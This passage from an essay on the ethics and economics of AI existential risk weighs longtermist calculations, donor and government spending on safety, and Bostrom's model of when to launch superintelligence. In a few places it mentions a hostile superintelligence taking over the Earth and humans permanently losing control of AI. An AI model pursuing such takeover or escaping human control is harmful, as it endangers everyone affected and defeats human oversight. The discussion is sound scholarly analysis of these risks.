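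Thorstad tries several ways of making the future more valuable, assuming a 20% risk per century and a 10% cut in this century's risk. If every century has equal value, the cut gains the value of 0.1 centuries. The gain rises to 0.5 if value grows in proportion to time, 4.5 if it grows with the square of time, and about 60 if it grows with the cube, as it would if humanity spread through the galaxy in every direction at once. With constant value, even a 10% cut in every future century's risk would gain only five-ninths of a century. The gains become enormous only when the risk per century is small.

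So the astronomical figures depend on the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk is one in six this century and one in a million in every later century. If we survive this century, we can expect a million more instead of six. Cutting this century's risk by 10% then gains 0.1 × 1/6 × 1,000,000, or about 16,700 centuries, which is about 167,000 times as much as before.

The danger also has to pass quickly. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first person should do almost anything to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die within the year even if they survive Saturday, and would do better to enjoy the time left. His results for humanity follow the same pattern. The table gives the gain, in centuries, from cutting this century's risk by 10% if risk stays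 at 20% during the perilous period.

| Later risk per century | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

### Whether safe superintelligence would end the danger

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting risk to fall. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. But even if humanity became perfectly united, a world government would have only about twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk as a country with 5% of the world's population, because it would have twenty times as many people to protect. Risk would have to fall by a factor of thousands. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids and volcanoes, but a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could probably deal with a colony on Mars.

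Thorstad has more respect for an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, they gain less from consuming more and have more to lose by dying, so a rational society would spend a growing share of its income on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, this can eventually push risk toward zero. Thorstad objects that the model ties danger to consumption, whereas pessimists worry mainly about technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine built to push asteroids away from the Earth could also be used to push one toward it.

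The reason that matters most for this foundation is safe superintelligence, which Thorstad sets aside in a footnote as too complicated for the paper. A superintelligence that did what we wanted could spot an engineered virus early, design a vaccine within days and check that states were keeping their treaties. Greaves and MacAskill fear that a dictator could use such a system to rule for as long as civilisation lasts, because the system could watch everyone, copy itself and never die. If AI can make a tyranny permanent, it could presumably do the same for a safe and decent society, so anyone who accepts the argument about tyranny should take that possibility seriously too.

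A fall in risk to one in a million per century is harder to believe. Several states and companies might have superintelligence and could still go to war. Each system might build a more capable successor, which someone would have to make safe too. Putting a single system in charge would avoid those problems, but that system would need so much power that a flaw in its goals could be catastrophic. Many people would also consider permanent rule by one machine a loss of humanity's potential, even if the machine were safe.

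But the longtermist doesn't have to be confident that the risk will fall. Suppose there is a 1% chance that surviving this century brings the risk per century down to one in a million, and a 99% chance that it stays at one in six. A 10% cut in this century's risk then has an expected gain of about 167 centuries, over a thousand times more than if the risk were sure to stay high. Thorstad's modest figure holds only if we are almost certain that the danger will never pass, and nothing in his paper supports that much certainty. The drawback of this reply is that nearly all the value comes from a future we think very unlikely.

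### Other risks and smaller populations

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, makes further corrections, including one to Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives, if the Earth could support 10¹⁶ more people over a billion years. The claim is true only if the reduction applies to the total risk over the billion years. After such a reduction, humanity would have at least a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, which requires the average risk per century to be below about two in a million. A donor today can affect this century's risk but can do very little about the risk a million centuries from now.

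Another mistake is to ignore other causes of extinction. A 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated, on one of its three models, that spending $250 billion on biosecurity would save a year of life for between $31 and $1,600. Thorstad recalculated this with a 20% risk of extinction from all causes in every century, and assumed that the spending reduced biological risk only in the present century. The cost rose to between $60,000 and $3.1 million. GiveWell's best charities save a year of life for about $100. This correction may weaken the case for AI safety less than the case for biosecurity, because a safe superintelligence might also prevent a nuclear war, which a vaccine can't do.

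His last correction lowers the number of future people. The estimates of 10¹⁴ and above assume that humanity will fill whatever space it has, but birth rates are falling almost everywhere. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if women settle at an average of 1.66 children each, only another 20 to 30 billion people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. If the number is 30 billion and the other original assumptions hold, $100 spent on AI safety saves about 0.03 future lives, roughly the same as $100 spent on bed nets.

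The nets might even add more lives than AI safety work, because in a shrinking population nobody takes the place of a child who dies. At 1.66 births per woman, each generation is about four-fifths the size of the one before. Saving a child therefore adds about five lives, counting the child and all later descendants, and $100 of nets adds roughly 0.13 lives. For similar reasons, Alexandrie and Eden (2025) argue in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that preventing extinction is not uniquely cost-effective in standard population models. A large war or famine could prevent a tenth or a hundredth as many future lives as extinction would.

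Nobody can forecast birth rates for a thousand years, and conscious computer programs could multiply without births. As with the time of perils, a small chance of a huge population outweighs everything else in an expected-value calculation. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 0.01% chance of settling the Milky Way contributes at least 10³² people to the expected total. Whether this should decide what the foundation does depends on how far to trust expected value when the chances are very small.

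### Gambling on very small chances

Spending the foundation's $1 million on AI safety would lower the risk of catastrophe by one in 100 million. About 250 people whom bed nets could have saved would die, and almost certainly nobody would benefit. Greaves and MacAskill consider an even starker choice, between saving a thousand lives for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but most people feel that saving the thousand must at least be permissible. Greaves and MacAskill call this one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

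Rejecting such gambles has a consequence that is hard to accept. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a long series of options. The first saves a thousand lives for certain. The next has a 99.9% chance of saving vastly more, and each later option offers a slightly lower chance of saving vastly more again. After about 28,000 steps, the chance is one in a trillion. If each option is better than the one before it, then the last is better than the first. Someone who prefers the first must therefore, at some step, refuse a slightly lower chance of success no matter how many more lives it could save, and no particular step looks like a sensible place to do so.

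Greaves and MacAskill also reply that the chances aren't so small for society as a whole. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and wearing a helmet for the ride isn't considered fanatical. On their figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000, which is ten times the cyclist's risk. They concede that the reply is weaker for a single donor. A $10,000 gift lowers the risk by one in ten billion, and there are few everyday examples of sensible people acting on odds that small.

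In *Evaluating strong longtermism*, Heikkinen (2022) builds on this difference between donors and society. He recommends tail discounting, which gives less weight to extreme outcomes at both ends of the range, and he treats strong longtermism as a guide for states, not for private life. This would let the foundation buy nets in good conscience. But large programmes consist of small contributions. A thousand foundations with $1 million each could together lower the risk by one in 100,000, but if each ignores its own share as too small to matter, the programme never happens. Many people vote in national elections even though they face the same problem.

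### Not knowing the long-run effects

Almost anything we do changes the distant future in ways we can't foresee. Even a trip to the shops can affect who is alive centuries from now. Greaves and MacAskill accept this but think such effects cancel out, because we have no reason to expect more good than harm from them.

It is less convincing to assume that good and bad effects cancel out when we have specific reasons to expect both. Safety researchers helped develop the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. This made the models better behaved, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell, which drew huge investment into building more powerful systems. It isn't obvious whether the world is safer. Greaves and MacAskill respond that it would be too pessimistic to think AI safety work is no more likely to help than to do harm. That is probably right for carefully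 chosen projects. However, the 1% in their calculation is a net figure. It would be the same if $1 billion prevented 3% of catastrophes and caused another 2%, and a small error in either number could then make the net effect harmful.

Some philosophers think that with so little evidence we should use a range of probabilities rather than a single one. If the overall effect of spending $1 billion on AI safety could reasonably be anything from −1% to +1%, then AI safety is neither better nor worse than bed nets. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable range would include values low enough for the nets to win, though they are less sure of this than of their single estimate. To bring AI safety down to 0.001 lives per $100, they had to combine the smallest population with a 0.001% risk of catastrophe and spending that removed only 0.001% of that risk, a combination they call unreasonable.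 They don't consider a range that extends below zero, which would be a bigger problem for their argument.

The comparison also leaves out considerations that nobody has thought of yet. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would probably have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and would have overlooked the value of science. They answer that we can still act rationally on what we know now. Thorstad takes a similar worry further, arguing that if respected calculations left out background risk and birth rates, they have probably left out other things too, and we can't tell in which direction those would change the answer.

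The distant effects of saving 250 children are as hard to foresee as those of a research grant, so not knowing them isn't automatically a reason to choose the nets. The figure of 0.025 lives leaves out everything that happens after a child survives. A donor who chooses the nets for their known benefits is assuming that the unknown effects of both options cancel out.

The foundation could also respond to uncertainty by funding research into which safety projects work, or by investing the money and giving it away when more is known. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to pay out over two centuries, and by 1990 Boston's share had grown to almost $5 million. But if the decisive years for AI come in the next decade or two, a fund that pays out in 2226 will be too late to influence them.

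### From better to obligatory

Even if AI safety is the better option, the foundation isn't necessarily obliged to choose it, since we are often free to do less than the best. Greaves and MacAskill argue that we lose this freedom when enough is at stake, we would sacrifice comparatively little, and the better option involves no serious wrongdoing. Saving a drowning child is one such case. Similarly, most people accept duties in wartime that would be unreasonable in peacetime, because more is at stake.

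When a charity funds AI safety researchers instead of bed nets, the people who would have slept under the nets bear the loss, just as other people do when a government takes money from hospitals. Charitable giving seems to meet the conditions above because the trustees, who would give the money away anyway, sacrifice nothing themselves.

One objection on their behalf is that small benefits to many people may not add up to a duty. Suppose we can either save one person's life or cure any number of mild headaches. On a fully aggregative view, enough headaches outweigh the life. A non-aggregative view goes by the strongest individual claim, however many people are on the other side. Partially aggregative views allow adding only when the harms are fairly similar, so ten serious disabilities could outweigh one death, but headaches never could. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge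 from anti-aggregative moral views*, argues that everyone except full aggregators should reject the principle that large enough stakes create a duty.

His main example is close to the foundation's choice. Sarah has $1 million to donate. GiveDirectly, which hands cash to very poor families, would certainly help about a thousand households with it. An AI research institute would have a tiny chance of helping a vast number of future people. If a claim weakens as the chance of benefiting falls, each future person has almost no claim on Sarah, while each household has a strong one. The philosopher Emma Curran reaches a similar conclusion whether we judge claims by people's prospects beforehand or by what actually happens to them.

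Heikkinen borrows a case from Frick to show why prospects might matter. One vaccine leaves each of a million children with a 1% chance of dying. Another saves all of them except 10,000 already identifiable children, who will certainly die. The expected number of deaths is the same, but the first vaccine seems clearly better because no child faces more than a small risk.

Greaves and MacAskill think this way of reasoning rules out too much. A British man deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could barely affect anyone else's chances, yet he may have had a duty to go. They concede that he wasn't refusing to save many identified people, which is what troubles the critics about the foundation's choice.

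Nobody can identify the people bed nets save, either. On GiveWell's figures, about 700 extra nets prevent one death, so if two people sleep under each, a net lowers each person's chance of dying by roughly 1 in 1,400. The people in Congo therefore have weaker claims than Sarah's households do. But the foundation's $1 million for AI safety improves each living person's chances by only 1 in 100 million, and a possible future person's by even less, since most possible people will never be born. The people who would get nets still have the strongest claims, by a factor of about 70,000.

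That factor depends on how much money we consider at once. A $1 billion programme would improve everyone's chances by 1 in 100,000. If we use the experts' 3% risk instead of 0.1%, the improvement would be about 1 in 3,300, which is close enough to 1 in 1,400 that we could add up the claims on a partially aggregative view. Eight billion people would have a claim of that size, so together their claims could outweigh those for bed nets. Someone could then reject every foundation's $1 million grant to AI safety but support a programme made up of a thousand such grants, which is awkward for anyone who judges each decision separately.

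Frick treats individual claims as only part of what makes an act right, since otherwise we could never let one identified person die to save a great many unidentified others. On that view, a large enough difference in expected lives could outweigh the stronger claims. Heikkinen accepts this, and stipulates that the AI option in Sarah's case is only moderately better in expectation. He also thinks longtermists would do best to attack limits on aggregation directly, because few real projects offer future people more than small benefits or small chances of benefit. The number of future people therefore affects our duties as well as the value of our options. With 10²⁴ people to come, even a believer in individual claims might have to give up the nets, but if the risk stays at one in six, the foundation may buy them.

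## A government budget: how much precaution present people would buy for themselves

A government mostly protects its own citizens, and it will pay far more to save each of their lives than a foundation, which can look anywhere in the world for lives to save cheaply. Its citizens' desire to stay alive may therefore be enough to justify spending on AI safety or vaccines, without an estimate of how many people will ever live.

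### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is economists' term for the sum that a government will spend to prevent one expected death. They derive it from what people will pay to avoid small risks, which they estimate from surveys, from spending on things like smoke alarms, or from how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $1,420 to remove it. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives a value of $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

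In a country of 330 million people, about the population of the United States, a measure that cuts the risk of everyone dying by 0.1 percentage points saves 330,000 lives on average. At $14.2 million each, those lives are worth about $4.7 trillion, or $14,200 for every person in the country. American GDP is about $31 trillion, so the United States could spend about 15% of a year's output on the measure and break even, without counting anyone who hasn't been born.

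The method works best for small risks. Hardly anyone could pay $14.2 million to escape certain death, so the price people will pay per unit of risk must fall as the risk grows. A government also can't buy every safety measure that passes the test. At $14.2 million a life, a full year of American output would save about 2.2 million people, and around three million Americans die each year. Agencies also apply the method unevenly. According to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026), the US Environmental Protection Agency has stopped putting a dollar value on the lives that its new clean air rules save.

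### A $400 billion programme

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that this ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports far more spending on catastrophe prevention. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Their risk estimates for the next hundred years come from Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if it is constant. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

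Their programme would run for a decade and cost less than $400 billion. Nearly all the money would go towards protection against pandemics, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment and a network to detect new pathogens in waste water. Only about $10 billion would go to nuclear risk and another $10 billion to AI safety and governance. They assume that the programme would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.

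They then make several assumptions that lower the programme's estimated value. They value each life at only $7 million, discount the benefits at 7% a year, and assume that the government pays everything at the start of the decade while the benefits come only at the end. The programme is still worth $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans who are already alive. With the current value of $14.2 million a life, the total would be about $1.3 trillion.

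The weak point is the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds that fit our evidence and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and their best estimate is five times higher. But a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is about 5% of the risk they assume. If the true risk were a tenth as large and the programme removed the same share of it, the benefit to Americans alive today would fall to about $52 billion, far below the cost.

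The case for the pandemic measures doesn't depend on such speculative estimates. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost. The case for the AI measures is harder to check, but they would cost much less. On the same cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion on them would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

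#### What longtermism would add

Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should ask governments for this policy and no more. If a government regarded the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss, it might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, or hold back useful technologies that carried even a very small risk, and voters would soon remove it.

They also argue that the more modest policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the best projects for saving lives soon are often the best for preventing extinction, and each further project reduces the risk by less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and, if it does, a 10% chance that it destroys humanity's future, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance cuts the total risk by half a percentage point, and then halving the other cuts it by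 only another quarter of a point.

The main exception is what Shulman and Thornley call pure longtermist goods, such as refuges, which save too few people alive today to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. They would fund these only as far as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of later generations. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion a year. Longtermists could then try to persuade them to give more.

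"Almost as much" may still leave a large gap by longtermist standards. If the modest policy left the risk of extinction 0.01 percentage points higher, that would mean 800,000 more expected deaths among people alive now and, with 10¹⁴ people still to come, an expected loss of ten billion future lives.

### Jones: a share of GDP

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts with a comparison to Covid. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP, largely by limiting their own activity, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think the danger from AI is at least that great, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones admits that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount for Covid. The virus was also already killing people, while an AI catastrophe may never come.

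In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety for about ten years, then faces a single chance of extinction. If s is the share of income spent on safety, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. American agencies have typically used $10 million, which is about 180 times the yearly consumption of $56,000 per person. If the risk is 1% and effectiveness is 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

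Jones's main results use a baseline case in which the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The table shows how much the country should spend each year under these assumptions, and how that amount changes when he varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
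| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| Catastrophe comes after 20 years, not 10 | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with the risk anywhere from zero to 2% and wide ranges for the other assumptions. Counting only people alive now, the amount worth spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In another 33% it was zero, mostly because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. A risk of 0.1% would also justify no spending in the baseline case. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said 1% of GDP was more than $310 billion a year and called the right amount "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

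These percentages look too high even by Jones's own value of a life. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. In the baseline case, spending all of it would lower the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million a life. Yet spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost almost $135,000 per person. The cause seems to be mismatched units. The model measures income over a ten-year period but values a life in single years of consumption, which makes a life count for ten times too much. With matching units, the baseline case would justify spending only if the risk was above about 2.4%.

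This doesn't undermine the case for the $400 billion programme, because Jones assumes that safety is extremely expensive. Shulman and Thornley expect each dollar of their programme to lower the risk about 30 times as much as a dollar would if a year's GDP were spent on safety in Jones's baseline. The first few billion dollars of neglected research could plausibly do far more good than an average few billion out of $31 trillion.

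Other models rest on the assumption that safety requires much less sacrifice. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, measures that sacrifice by the AI services customers give up. In one scenario, computing power is moved to safety research, and customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the final 18 months of development, or about two months' worth. The chance that humans permanently lose control of AI falls from 25% to 14%. Most customers would surely accept that trade if they believed the figures, but the 25% and the rate at which computing power produces safety are both assumptions.

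People may also pay more if they expect AI to make the survivors rich. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, finds that a planner who expects lasting abundance if humanity survives would give up 70% or more of yearly consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This figure measures how much the planner values survival and doesn't show whether spending could secure it.

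### Passing the test and coming first

A programme can be worth funding without being the best use of the money. The American government will spend up to $14.2 million to save a life, about 3,500 times what it costs to prevent a death with bed nets. Someone who cares equally about everyone alive today, wherever they live, therefore has cheaper ways to save lives. For this reason, critics of the argument from present people's interests say that existential risk is the top priority only if future people count.

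Who is right depends on how large the risk is and how much spending reduces it. Suppose, as Greaves and MacAskill do, that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, and that the catastrophe would come soon and kill everyone. The table shows the cost of saving one life in expectation, first counting all eight billion people and then only 330 million Americans.

| Risk that everyone dies | Cost per life, worldwide | Cost per American life |
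|---|---|---|
| 10% | $125 | $3,000 |
| 3% | $420 | $10,000 |
| 1% | $1,250 | $30,000 |
| 0.3% | $4,200 | $100,000 |
| 0.1% | $12,500 | $300,000 |
| 0.01% | $125,000 | $3 million |
| 0.001% | $1.25 million | $30 million |

Bed nets save a life for about $4,100, so safety spending saves more lives per dollar only if the risk is above about 0.3%. For the American government, the spending is worthwhile at any risk above about 0.002%, or 1 in 47,000. If the risk is between these two levels, the government should fund the work for its citizens' sake, but a donor who wants to save as many living people as possible should buy nets. If $1 billion removed only 0.1% of the risk, the levels would be 3% and 0.02%.

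The 2022 tournament's estimates of extinction by AI this century, 3% from experts and 0.38% from superforecasters, are both above 0.3%. But the table assumes that the catastrophe would come soon, and people alive now lose less if it comes late. Someone with 32.5 years left would lose all of them if it came this year and none if it came in 2070. If the risk is spread evenly over a century, that person loses about five years on average, so the protection is worth about a sixth as much. Safety spending would then still be a better use of money than bed nets at the experts' 3%, though by less than two to one, but a much worse one at the superforecasters' 0.38%.

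*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, an early estimate that counted only people already alive, came to a similar conclusion. It assumed 7.6 billion people with an average of 32.5 years left to live, and a 1% risk of extinction spread evenly over the century. The estimated cost was between $1,500 and $26,000 per year of life saved. That is good value compared with medical care in rich countries, where spending $100,000 for a healthy year of life is common, but poor value compared with GiveWell's best charities, at about $100 per year of life.

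Spending more on safety work also weakens the case for putting existential risk first. If the risk is 3% and falls soon, an extra dollar for safety work initially does ten times as much good as a dollar for bed nets. If the good done by an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending on safety, the two are equal once that spending has grown tenfold. Spending could grow about 1,400-fold before an extra dollar failed the American government's own cost-benefit test.

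### Whether awareness of the risk makes people give up

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that people who learn of a higher extinction risk will be less willing to pay to prevent it. In their model, people discount the future only because they might not live to see it. Each year a person faces a risk m of ordinary death and a risk M that humanity dies out. A purely selfish person therefore multiplies the value of next year's consumption by (1 − m)(1 − M). A parent who cares as much about descendants as about themselves, in a family of constant size, multiplies it only by 1 − M, because new members replace those who die ordinary deaths, whereas extinction would kill the whole family.

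Suppose m is 2%, and people raise their estimate of M from 0.1% a year to 1% a year. The selfish person's expected future shrinks from 48 years to 34, and the family's from 1,000 years to 100. Removing one percentage point of this year's risk is now worth 30% less to the selfish person and 90% less to the family.

However, there is usually more risk to remove when the danger is greater. If a measure would eliminate a tenth of this year's risk, however large, the tenfold increase makes the measure about seven times as valuable to the selfish person and leaves its value to the family unchanged. The paradox therefore applies to measures that remove a fixed number of percentage points. Growiec and Prettner also allow an exception for measures that people believe will work, because these would lower M again and restore people's patience. Most protective measures a government proposes would have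 to meet that condition anyway. Their model is better suited to explaining why people who see no remedy would rather spend their money now.

### What voters would buy, and what they would not

A democracy can justify spending up to $14,200 per person for each tenth of a percentage point it cuts from the risk of everyone's death, even if its voters care only about themselves and their children. Spread over ten years, that is about 1.5% of GDP a year. A cut of only 0.01 percentage points would still justify $47 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley put worldwide spending on catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million, hundreds of times less, though spending has grown since. The government would need good reason to believe that its programme could achieve the cut, and it should choose a cheaper programme if one could achieve the same cut.

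The limit also depends on the size of the country. A nation of five million would gain only $71 billion from the cut in risk that is worth $4.7 trillion to the United States, and it would gain just as much if another country paid. Many measures therefore make sense only if governments share the cost. Voters may not ask for these measures, since Americans in the survey by Coleman and colleagues ranked extinction risk sixth among eight issues.

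Caring about one's children extends the case by a few decades, and caring about grandchildren by a few more. Such concern doesn't justify a large sacrifice now to prevent a catastrophe in 2300, or a refuge that would save a few thousand strangers. Nor does it justify spending more than $14.2 million to save each additional life, or withholding a medicine that voters need because the technology behind it carries a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction. A government that did these things on a large scale would be asking its citizens to accept losses for people they will never meet, and it could justify that only by appealing to a duty to later generations.

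## When to launch superintelligence: safety gained by waiting against lives lost

People alive today could lose much more than tax money by waiting for safer AI. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, mostly from disease and old age. If superintelligence could cure these, people who died of them during a delay would miss out on far longer lives. But launching it too early could kill all eight billion people alive and prevent any future generations from being born.

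Nick Bostrom has published two papers on this trade-off that seem to contradict each other. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculated that people would have a longer life expectancy if superintelligence were launched now than if it were never launched, unless the risk of it killing everyone is above about 97%.

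### Whom the two papers count

The 2003 paper starts by estimating the potential lives lost through delay. Our local supercluster has about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each of them, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Even so, a small gain in safety can justify a long delay, because the stars will last for billions of years. A delay of ten million years loses only 1% of a billion years, and raising the chance of ever settling the supercluster by one percentage point gains at least as much. This comparison illustrates the trade-off and is not a recommendation to wait ten million years.

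The 97% figure comes from comparing two lifespans. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, which Bostrom gets by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of 73. He assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If p is the risk that the launch kills everyone, launching now is better than never launching when

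(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when p < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%

If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom compares this choice to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. In 2003, he had already considered the person-affecting view, on which extinction is bad because of what it does to people who would exist regardless. If none of them could survive to enjoy the benefits of advanced technology, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. But he thought it unreasonable to put their chance of surviving that long below about 1%. Someone who accepted this chance should "emphasize speed of technological development" and weigh the danger of dying of old age against the danger of extinction. His 2026 paper calculates that balance but, unlike the 2003 paper, leaves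 the impersonal view for later work.

### What a year of waiting must achieve

Delaying the launch is an alternative to launching now or never, because safety research can lower the risk during the delay. In Bostrom's basic model, 1 in 40 people dies each year before the launch, and the risk of a failed launch falls by a fixed percentage each year.

After a year's wait, only 97.5% of today's population would still be alive to benefit. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than about 2.5% of its present level. At a 20% risk, the chance of success is 80%, and 2.5% of that is two percentage points, so the risk must fall from 20% to 18%. At a 50% risk, a fall of 1.25 points is enough. If the risk is only 2%, waiting a year isn't worthwhile even if it eliminates the risk.

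The table shows the best delay in this model for different starting risks.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

In the model, the longest waits come when the starting risk is very high and safety progress is slow. Very fast progress removes the need for a long wait, and waiting doesn't reduce the risk if there is no progress. The model also allows a high risk at launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when it has dropped to about 19%.

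#### A death rate three times too high

The paper assumes a death rate of 1 in 40 a year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year. The actual figure is 62 million, or about 1 in 130. The assumed rate gives the right average lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over all ages, whereas most people alive today are young enough to have a very good chance of surviving the next decade. None of the paper's seven appendices corrects for this. In one, the death rate can change once AGI exists, but it stays at 1 in 40 until then.

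At the actual death rate, waiting a year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by about 0.8% in relative terms, so a 20% risk needs to fall by only about 0.6 percentage points instead of two. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about 11 years rather than eight months, and the risk at launch is about 6% rather than 19%. The true optimum is a little earlier, because today's population will die faster as it ages.

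### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three features of how people value their own lives. One is that people may care less about distant years, so he discounts future years by 3% a year. The 1,400 years count for about as much as 33 undiscounted ones, and the 40 years for about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching drops from 97% to 44%.

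Life after a successful launch might also be much better than life today. If it is twice as good, the limit rises again to 72% and the best delays get shorter, but this effect levels off. Even if life afterwards were 10,000 times better, people would still want to wait while the risk was falling quickly, because they would have to survive to enjoy it. With a large enough improvement, discounting favours an earlier launch, because impatient people don't want to wait for the better life.

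Finally, people may be cautious about gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom models this by valuing each additional year less than the one before, at a rate taken from health research, so a life 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much.

The next table adds these features one at a time, for a risk that falls by 10% a year.

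| Model | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3% discounting | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| And life twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| And caution | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The actual death rate matters less once the model includes impatience for a better life. In the third row, using that rate would change the result at a 20% risk from "launch now" to a delay of a little over two years.

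The economist Jones assumed a single moment of danger in his estimates of safety spending, but his paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) considers a continuing risk. As Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. How long it should run depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more.

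The acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. Suppose, as a simplified example, that AI raises consumption by 10% a year, carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life is currently worth six years' consumption. Running the AI for another year is worth the risk until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. If a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, that takes 40 years, with a 33% total risk of extinction. If the dollar is worth only a quarter as much, the planner should stop after four or five years, at a total risk of about 4%. Jones also found that people could accept far more risk if AI lowered death rates, so someone who expects AI to cure ageing has much more reason to gamble than someone who expects it to bring mainly wealth.

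### Priority to the worst off

People of different ages should want different launch dates. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. Waiting a year doesn't lower that person's life expectancy, so any fall in the risk of a failed launch makes waiting worthwhile. Someone of 85 with a 10% chance of dying this year should wait only if that risk will fall from 20% to about 11% or lower. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

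Prioritarians hold that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Bostrom thinks this favours an earlier launch, since the old and sick have few years left and poor people tend to die sooner than rich ones. One could object that a person of 85 has already had a full life, while a child who died in a failed launch would have had only a few years. If years after about 70 add little value, the best launch date is significantly later.

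Bostrom rejects that idea. He argues that old age seems to be worth less now because it brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could remove. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they have a stronger claim than children, and parents and grandparents might themselves deny that they do.

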